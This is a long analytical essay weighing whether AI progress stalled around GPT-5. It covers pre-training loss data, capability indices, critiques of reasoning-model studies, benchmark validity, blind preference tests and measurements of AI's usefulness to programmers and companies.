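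Newport acknowledged that GPT-5 was mainly a product of post-training. His account of the strategy is compatible with Epoch AI's, but he thought companies had changed course because pre-training had faltered, whereas Epoch AI thought post-training now gave more improvement for the money. Both explanations can be partly true. GPT-5's disappointing launch doesn't show which is right, because OpenAI had not made the model bigger.

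### Pre-training since then

OpenAI's figures for prediction error give the best long view of the question. Pachocki published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because he wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on prediction error, though he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. These errors mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37 per cent and GPT-4 about 40 per cent, while one recent model, with an error of 0.76, gave it about 47 per cent.

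In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This supports Newport's description of the period fairly well.

Then the error began to fall quickly, so whatever had held pre-training back at OpenAI was not permanent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster.

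The cause is less clear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then, around March 2026, released the benefit of two years of research in one model. If so, the steep line may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but granted that the test set, which comes from OpenAI's own code, is small.

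OpenAI's chart also plots error against date. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pre-training never plateaued and was merely "boring", but he said he would love to see the chart with training compute along the bottom. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better data and methods. The chart refutes the idea that pre-training was finished, but it is not a clean test of the scaling law.

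### What post-training achieved

Comparing the two kinds of training requires a common scale for ability, since most benchmarks are either too easy or too hard for most models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

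score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values that fit all the scores best. Two models can be compared in this way even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Epoch AI's public capability index uses the same method on a different numerical scale.

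Anthropic keeps its own version of this index, with many internal benchmarks added. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 paper, published some of the results alongside the models' prediction errors in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was replying to Pachocki, and his main objection was that prediction error takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures below for error and for Anthropic's index follow oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

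| Model | Prediction error | Anthropic's index | Capability in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, so their pre-training was probably similar in quality. On Anthropic's index, o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, which had much larger pre-training, is only 10 points ahead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal prediction errors, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. The two capability columns agree closely, but they are not independent, because Anthropic took most of its data on outside models from Epoch AI.

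On these measures, post-training did more than the one big attempt at scaling, which is a serious problem for Newport's claim that post-training does not strengthen models as thoroughly as scaling once did. Ho and colleagues also found that a single number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, which would be surprising if each new model had improved on only a few benchmarks. But Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, which suggests some specialisation.

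However, many of these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning should help most on those. Marcus made this point in February 2025. He thought that letting models reason for longer would help for a while, but noticed that everyone was demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where companies can produce huge amounts of verified training data. He doubted that it would work well in the "open-ended real world". His version of the claim about narrow gains is better than Newport's comparison with a software update, because he gives a reason and identifies where the gains should stop.

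Even in mathematics, the early signs were modest. Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence* (2025) reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests new models, did not find GPT-5 noticeably better at math. Fourteen months later, in October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof appeared in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

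Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude came in the same month.

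Models have since improved dramatically, at least in mathematics, despite Newport's claim that "no amount of tweaking" would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. Post-training doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Pachocki's post links OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematical results to a model with an error of about 0.76, far better pre-trained than anything available in 2025. Proofs are also among the easiest kinds of work to check, so these results don't refute Marcus's point about open-ended tasks. A company can't infer much from work on the Kakeya conjecture about whether a model would help with a messy negotiation.

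### How fast models improved

METR's time horizon, a measure of the kind Greenblatt used, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. These gains took about 33 and 29 months respectively, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods, and progress by this measure did not slow.

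Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 0.67. Progress was uneven. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scores only 1.77, so the sense of a stall in 2023 and early 2024 had some basis. About seven months after GPT-4o, o1 scored 0.51 higher. From o1 to GPT-5, the period in which the companies Marcus discussed were comparing models, the gain was 0.37 in eight months, which matches the average pace.

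With more data, the 2024 change looks lasting. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. When Newport asked in an article whether AI might not get much better, AI had been improving faster than before for about a year, at least on benchmarks.

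The current pace is probably faster still, but the evidence is harder to judge. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), was that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

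There are less dramatic readings. Mowshowitz accepted that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thought the unreleased models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one also fit the data well. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. They disagree about the size and cause of an acceleration, but none of them sees a plateau.

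Progress has also become harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and that it was hard for tests to keep up. Timing skilled people on a task becomes expensive when the task takes several weeks instead of an hour.

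### Better methods with the same compute

Newport's argument leaves out a major source of improvement. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training procedures that get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls to about a sixth each year. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that would compound to a gain of about 75 times, not far short of the hundredfold increase in compute that used to separate one GPT from the next. The estimate is uncertain, but even half that rate would produce a large gain.

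Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed for pre-training alone if it had followed the old trend. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's very best models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

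Size still matters, partly because many algorithmic improvements work only, or mainly, in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times more efficient and a very large one 4 times more efficient. A company that stopped building bigger models would lose some of these gains, so no one can neatly separate progress due to scale from progress due to ideas. Companies also need compute to test ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

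A plateau in one training method is thus much less significant than a plateau in AI as a whole. Lovely had already made this distinction in the Obsolete Newsletter in November 2024, when he wrote that the returns to larger pre-training seemed to be levelling off but that o1 offered another way forward. OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the years when its pre-training barely advanced.

Marcus's longest-running complaint was about a different claim. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written after a major AI conference in December 2025, he said he had always been arguing against the idea that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. He has a good case against that idea, since the companies themselves turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when size alone disappointed them. But in February 2025 he had also described the leading companies as making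 only "mild improvements" with essentially the same recipe, and that description has held up poorly.

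## Why benchmark scores can rise while users notice little

Marcus accepted in August 2025 that the newer models scored higher, and scores have kept rising since. Many daily users still saw little change when GPT-5 came out. The scores may have overstated the gain because the tests leaked or measured the wrong thing, in which case disappointed users were right about the model. Or the gain may have been real, but most people's questions were too easy to reveal it, so disappointed users were right only about their own tasks.

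Both explanations are partly true. Score inflation is well documented, but it cannot explain the whole rise. The two studies Newport cited against the newer models found real weaknesses, though few chatbot users would run into them. Hidden gains probably explain more of what ordinary users experienced in 2025 than inflation does.

### How a score can overstate a gain

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, reviewed by 29 experts. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Nearly every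 benchmark had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

The simplest problem is that models learn from a large part of the internet, where test questions often end up along with their answers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, whose training data ended around 2021. It did extremely well on programming problems from before that year and much worse on later ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on AIME, an American mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it was probably no harder, yet models did worse. The models may have seen the older questions in training.

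A score can also become inflated when no test questions leak and no one intends to cheat. When a field uses the same test, researchers keep the methods that raise its score and drop the others. After enough rounds, the methods suit the test better than the ability it is meant to measure. Post-training makes this easier, because a company can produce thousands of practice problems that resemble a well-known benchmark.

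Other tests never measured the intended skill. The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because it had learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Researchers at Apple found a similar weakness when they added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct total is 190, and subtracting the small kiwis gives the wrong answer of 185.

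Few benchmarks resemble a user's own work. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, while about 41 per cent used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of people in an invented conversation. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, even though small differences are often due to chance. Suppose two equally good models each have a 70 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on a 200-question test. If their mistakes are independent, their scores will differ by five percentage points or more in roughly three comparisons out of ten.

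These faults are serious, but they apply less directly to GPT-5's launch charts, because the review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Flawed tests also don't always exaggerate progress. If leaked questions add ten points to the scores of both last year's model and this year's, the difference between them is still correct. The gain is overstated only if leaks or tuning inflate the newer model's score more, which may well happen because old questions keep spreading online. But nobody could have leaked the answers to the previously unsolved mathematical problems that models solved in 2026, so leaks cannot explain all of the improvement, at least in mathematics.

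### Apple's puzzles

The two studies Newport cites were about reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Companies' claims of progress in 2025 rested largely on these models. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted to avoid the risk of leaked questions, so they tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust.

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, the model had to swap two rows of checkers, ferry pairs of people across a river, or restack blocks. The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without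 its extended thinking. They analysed 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

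Two findings suggested that the collapse was more than overload. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. And when the researchers gave the models a correct method to follow in the prompt, the collapse came at about the same point. The paper cites Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* in its call for more research into how well models manipulate symbols. Marcus defended the paper against seven common criticisms. The software developer Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to that defence but thought the puzzles were a more thorough version of the many trick questions that already exposed failings in language models.

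Lawsen (2025) raised the most damaging objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people. The models had still been given zero for failing to solve them. Apple's revised paper drops those sizes, though it attributes the change to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics". Apple's researchers reply that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

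In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. But on the Tower of Hanoi, the model still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

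Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers. This objection is weaker because, by his own corrected estimate, a 64,000-token limit would not matter until 12 or 13 disks, and most models had failed before nine. To explain those earlier failures, he suggested that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) later gave that idea some support. It sorted failures on the Tower of Hanoi into wrong attempts and cases where the model stopped and wrote that the task was too long. Early stopping made up 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for DeepSeek R1, both of which Apple had tested, but 11 per cent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also cut early stopping by more than half by further training a model on solutions that did not contain it, which suggests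 that it is more a habit than a fixed limit. Still, Apple's team also found many plain mistakes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around the fortieth of 255 moves.

A build-up of small errors may explain much of the rest. If a model gets each move right with probability p and cannot repair mistakes, it completes all 255 moves with probability p^255. That is about 8 per cent if p is 0.99 and 77 per cent if p is 0.999. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. But this account does not fit everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth with twelve, although a constant error rate would put the first mistake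 at about the same point in both.

Critics also objected to the ban on tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental set-up for the collapse. Apple's team replied that such programs are probably common in the training data, so writing one proves little. They compared using a program to using software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. That is a fair reply about reasoning, but it is less relevant to a company, which usually just wants the answer.

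Later models have done better, but their accuracy still collapses on harder puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a 2025 paper, GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions and dropped abruptly at some level of difficulty, often by more than half.

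*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) is the most informative follow-up because it covers much newer models. The models had to find the next term of a hidden logical formula, given all the earlier terms and some new data. With 15 earlier terms, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 10 attempts out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6. With 127 earlier terms, each was right in 3 out of 100. When the models could write and run code, Sol was right in 50 attempts out of 50 and Opus in 49.

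Apple's team had therefore found a real weakness in how models carry out long, exact procedures unaided, and later models shared it. But this is poor evidence that benchmark gains were fake, because a model can be very good at hard mathematics and still lose track of the steps in a long calculation. Koplow and colleagues themselves take reported solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

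### Arizona State's alphabet

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot easily tell whether a problem is new to it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University avoided this by training their own models from scratch on strings of letters. A chain of thought is a model's written intermediate steps. The researchers used two main operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the result of each.

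When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got everything right. When it used a new pair made from familiar operations, they got 0.01 per cent right. In some tests the models got the intermediate steps right but the final answer wrong, and in others they reached the right answer by the wrong steps. The second result was possible because APPLE becomes CCYRN whichever operation comes first, and a model that had learned only one order used it when the question asked for the other. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. The team concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of its training data.

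In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke made three objections to the August 2025 version of the paper. First, the model had only about 600,000 adjustable values, which he considered far too few for anything like the reasoning of a commercial system. Second, the task involved no reasoning, since the model only had to apply fixed rules. Real reasoning models try an approach, detect that it is failing and try another, but the letter puzzles did not allow for that. Third, the team did not compare the model with people, who also rely on familiar patterns and do badly outside their own field.

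A later version of the paper largely answers the objection about size. The team trained models with up to 3 billion adjustable values and adapted two public models with 8 and 14 billion, and all of them showed similar weaknesses. But the task still consists of applying fixed rules, so Goedecke's second objection stands. The researchers also acknowledge that letter strings lack the richness of natural language, and that they cannot measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's secret training data. Because that data is secret, nobody outside the companies can properly repeat the experiment on GPT-5 or its successors.

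Another of their results suggests the brittleness matters less in practice. When the team added examples of the new kind, amounting to about 0.015 per cent of the training data, the models quickly learned to handle them. Marcus could reasonably call this patching, because each addition fixes only one pattern. But if a company trains its model on nearly everything its customers ask about, the product will seldom fail them. It would still fail on some unusual requests, and customers couldn't tell which ones from an average score.

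### Real gains that easy tasks hide

Even a perfectly valid test can show a large gain that users hardly see. The S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' formula, called the logistic function, can also describe a person's own tasks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task. If a new model's ability is one unit higher, x rises by 1 on every task.

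| Task | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (x rises from 0 to 1) | 50% | 73% | 50, then 27 |
| Easy (x rises from 2.94 to 3.94) | 95% | 98% | 5, then 2 |

The improvement in ability is the same in both rows. A benchmark full of hard tasks would go up by 23 points, and the company would put that gain in a launch chart. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and polite emails would see three more good answers in every hundred. Users don't run formal tests on their everyday requests, and one who did would have to try more than 500 easy tasks with each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. About 65 tasks with each model would be enough for the hard ones.

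A change that a person cannot notice may still be valuable to a company. If a company runs a million easy tasks a year through the model, its failures would drop from 50,000 to about 19,000.

Short tasks hide gains in a further way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of many steps in which any single mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of finishing a task of length

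H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, the task length it can complete half the time, H, is about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, H is about 693 steps. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, but someone who asks for one step at a time would find both models practically flawless, because errors would only fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

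Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show that the formula is too simple in assuming that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. Ordinary models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because their earlier mistakes, still visible in the text, made new ones more likely. Reasoning models largely avoided this. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In the summer of 2025 few people were giving ChatGPT jobs of 2,000 steps, so most had no occasion to notice the difference.

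A running total is also very easy to check, unlike much of what people ask a chatbot. There is no answer key for an awkward letter to a landlord or advice about a new job, and most benchmarks avoid such questions. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81 per cent relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer, and 13 per cent used human ratings. Reinforcement learning also favours tasks with easily checked answers, so gains on open-ended work may well be smaller, as Marcus suspected. Those gains are much harder to measure, though, and a lack of measurements is not evidence that there was no gain.

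Both explanations apply in such cases. A benchmark may accurately measure how well a model solves programming problems with automatic checks, and still mislead a reader who takes its score as a measure of everything the model does.

### What a blind comparison can detect

A blind comparison is the most direct way to find out what users notice. A person asks a question, sees two answers without the models' names, and picks the better one. This removes the influence of a famous name or a badly received launch. Public ranking sites such as LMArena collect large numbers of these votes and turn them into ratings similar to those of chess players. On the Elo scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins is

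P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings. This is the logistic curve again, with different units. If the models have equal ratings, each wins half the time. A lead of 50 points gives the better model about 57 per cent of the votes, so it still loses 43 times in 100.

A 57 per cent share of votes is a real lead and can put a model at the top of a ranking, but one person could easily miss it. If someone made nine comparisons, there would be about a one in three chance that the weaker model won most of them. Distinguishing a 57 per cent share from an even split with reasonable confidence would take roughly 380 votes. A company can thus truthfully announce that people prefer its new model, even though most of them could not confirm it from their own use.

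Ratings have weaknesses too. Voters choose the questions, and if both models answer most of them well, their ratings will be close even when one model is far better at hard tasks. Voters may also reward a confident or friendly answer that is wrong.

A preference test does not measure whether people can tell two models apart. Suppose half the voters like a warm, chatty model and the other half like a brisk one. Each model gets 50 per cent of the votes and the ratings are equal, although every voter sees the difference immediately. To test whether users perceive a difference, a researcher should show them labelled samples from both models, then a new answer, and ask which model wrote it. People who cannot tell will be right about half the time. Only this kind of test could support the claim that users no longer perceive differences, though people often treat a tied vote as proof that two models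 are much the same.

The people who signed the petition to bring back GPT-4o had clearly noticed that its replacement was different, and they disliked the change. Unlike participants in a blind test, they knew which model they were using, and OpenAI had just taken away the one they were used to, which would annoy people even if the replacement were better. They were also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and probably among the most attached to the old model, so the petition doesn't show what the average user preferred. But it does show that a model can score higher on benchmarks while becoming worse for some of its users, because a mathematics test doesn't measure warmth.

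### From GPT-4 straight to GPT-5

How large an improvement seems also depends on which model the user had before. Someone who tried GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 and didn't use ChatGPT again until the day GPT-5 appeared would go from 1.60 to about 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale of capability, a gain of 1.05. Someone who had been using o3 the week before would gain only about 0.14, less than a seventh as much.

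Most people who followed AI closely, including many reviewers and journalists, had already received most of the improvement in stages, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

The argument does not easily explain why many ordinary ChatGPT users who went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 were unimpressed. They had never tried o3, which paying customers could pick from a menu, so their gain on paper was about 0.88, close to that of the imaginary returning user. One likely reason is that the router often sent their questions to a weaker version of GPT-5. Another is that their questions were easy. Even the returning user might see no improvement in a birthday invitation, and would need to try a hard programming problem to see what had changed.

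One reader who commented on Newport's website paid for OpenAI's models and for Grok, and reported large gains in productivity while using o3 and Grok 4. Another, who had a doctorate in a very specialised field and whose employer allowed only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, found ChatGPT terrible at almost everything they had trained to do. Someone replied that GPT-5 Thinking would be a huge improvement, so the specialist tried it on a puzzle from work.

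This was the right test for the argument from hidden gains because it put a hard question to a much stronger model. The specialist wrote that the answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but was still full of confident nonsense. When they objected, the model apologised and offered references for further reading. The specialist knew these were fake because the supposed author was the person who had originally asked them the question.

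## Were newer models more useful to companies?

Marcus's remark was about what companies get out of models, and it was probably close to right when he made it. In August 2025 there was little good evidence that most companies gained much from any AI model, old or new, and hardly anyone had measured whether newer models helped them more than older ones. Within about six months, many software developers were describing a large change, and some measurements support their accounts. There is much less evidence of a change outside software.

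### Why he might not have heard

Marcus heard little from companies about the 2025 models being much more useful, and he inferred that they probably weren't. This assumes that companies would have said so if the models had been much more useful, and that he would have heard them. He didn't spell out this reasoning, and every step of it is doubtful, but his remark is weak without it.

Companies need time to find out how useful a new model is to them. Before a bank can use one in its customer-service chat, it has to test the model, satisfy its lawyers and security staff, and train the people who will work with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for less than six months when Newport's article appeared, so many companies may still have been using models from 2024. Some buy AI inside a product such as a word processor and may not know which model they have. Software companies that access a model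 over the internet can often switch to a new one in an afternoon, so they should have noticed an improvement first.

Satisfied companies have reasons to keep quiet, especially around a known critic, but many executives also like to impress investors by talking about AI, so the reports could be biased in either direction. When Marcus did hear praise, he discounted it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, reports that Marcus called Matt Shumer's February 2026 essay "weaponized hype" and noted that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. It was fair to ask for data, but someone who asks for it only when the news is good will end up with an overly negative sample.

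Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the new models are much more useful. A well-placed observer might have a 90 per cent chance of hearing a lot of praise if they are, and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. If that observer hears little praise, the chance that the models are not much more useful rises from 50 to 90 per cent. For a known critic, the chances of hearing a lot of praise might be 40 and 10 per cent, so if the critic hears little, the chance that the models are not much more useful rises only to 60 per cent. Direct measurements should count for much more than a critic hearing little praise.

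### What was known in August 2025

The most careful of those measurements was a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, on a large open-source project. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 jobs, which were about two hours long. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had about 1.1 million lines of code. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

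The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. The jobs instead took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

Becker and colleagues rejected the common reading of this trial as proof that AI was useless to programmers. Someone who knows a large, old project very well has less to gain from help than a newcomer does, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The trial also compared work done with AI to work done without it, so it didn't measure whether 2025 models were more useful than 2024 ones.

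The gap between how fast the programmers felt and how fast they were matters more to Marcus's claim than the slowdown does. If skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, then what companies say about a model is poor evidence for or against his claim. The programmers overrated AI, which helps Marcus a little, because companies inclined to overrate AI were still not raving to him about the new models. But the same error could hide progress. Someone who believes that last year's model saved 20 per cent of their time, when it saved none, may feel no change when this year's model really does save 20 per cent.

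On the day The New Yorker published Newport's article, METR (2025) reported another experiment in which AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests, was badly formatted or otherwise fell short of the project's standards. Such code would pass a benchmark that only runs automatic checks, even though a company would have to pay someone to finish it.

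Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers allows a rough comparison with the year before. The blogger Dubach reports that the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70 to 60 per cent, and that 66 per cent complained of answers that were "almost right but not quite". This is close to what Marcus said he was hearing, and it comes from people who would have been among the first to try new models. But opinion of a tool can worsen even as the tool improves, for instance when employers push it on reluctant staff.

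The GenAI Divide, a report from MIT's NANDA project, became famous about a week after Newport's article for its much gloomier finding that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior managers and a review of some 300 public projects, a small and informal base for such a precise number. The number also sounds worse than it is, because it includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. The report estimated that 60 per cent of organisations had looked into a specialised AI system, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one to work successfully, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

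Ordinary chatbots did considerably better in the same report. Its main criticism was that tools did not learn from feedback or fit the way a company worked, rather than that the models were poor. If that is right, a better model would not have helped most of these companies much. But the NANDA project develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had some stake in that diagnosis.

Few companies seem to have been in a position to judge. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, only about 9 per cent were using AI to produce goods or services that summer, up from under 4 per cent in the autumn of 2023. All of this evidence is consistent with Marcus's remark, but it is also consistent with the 2025 models being much better and most companies not having used them yet.

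### The same work with thirteen different models

A researcher can separate those two possibilities only by giving similar people the same work but different models. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this twice.

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each worked with one of thirteen models or with none, and earned a bonus for good work. With each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3 per cent less time per text and received slightly better grades. The time savings were larger for slower translators, at 21 per cent, than for faster ones, at 5 per cent.

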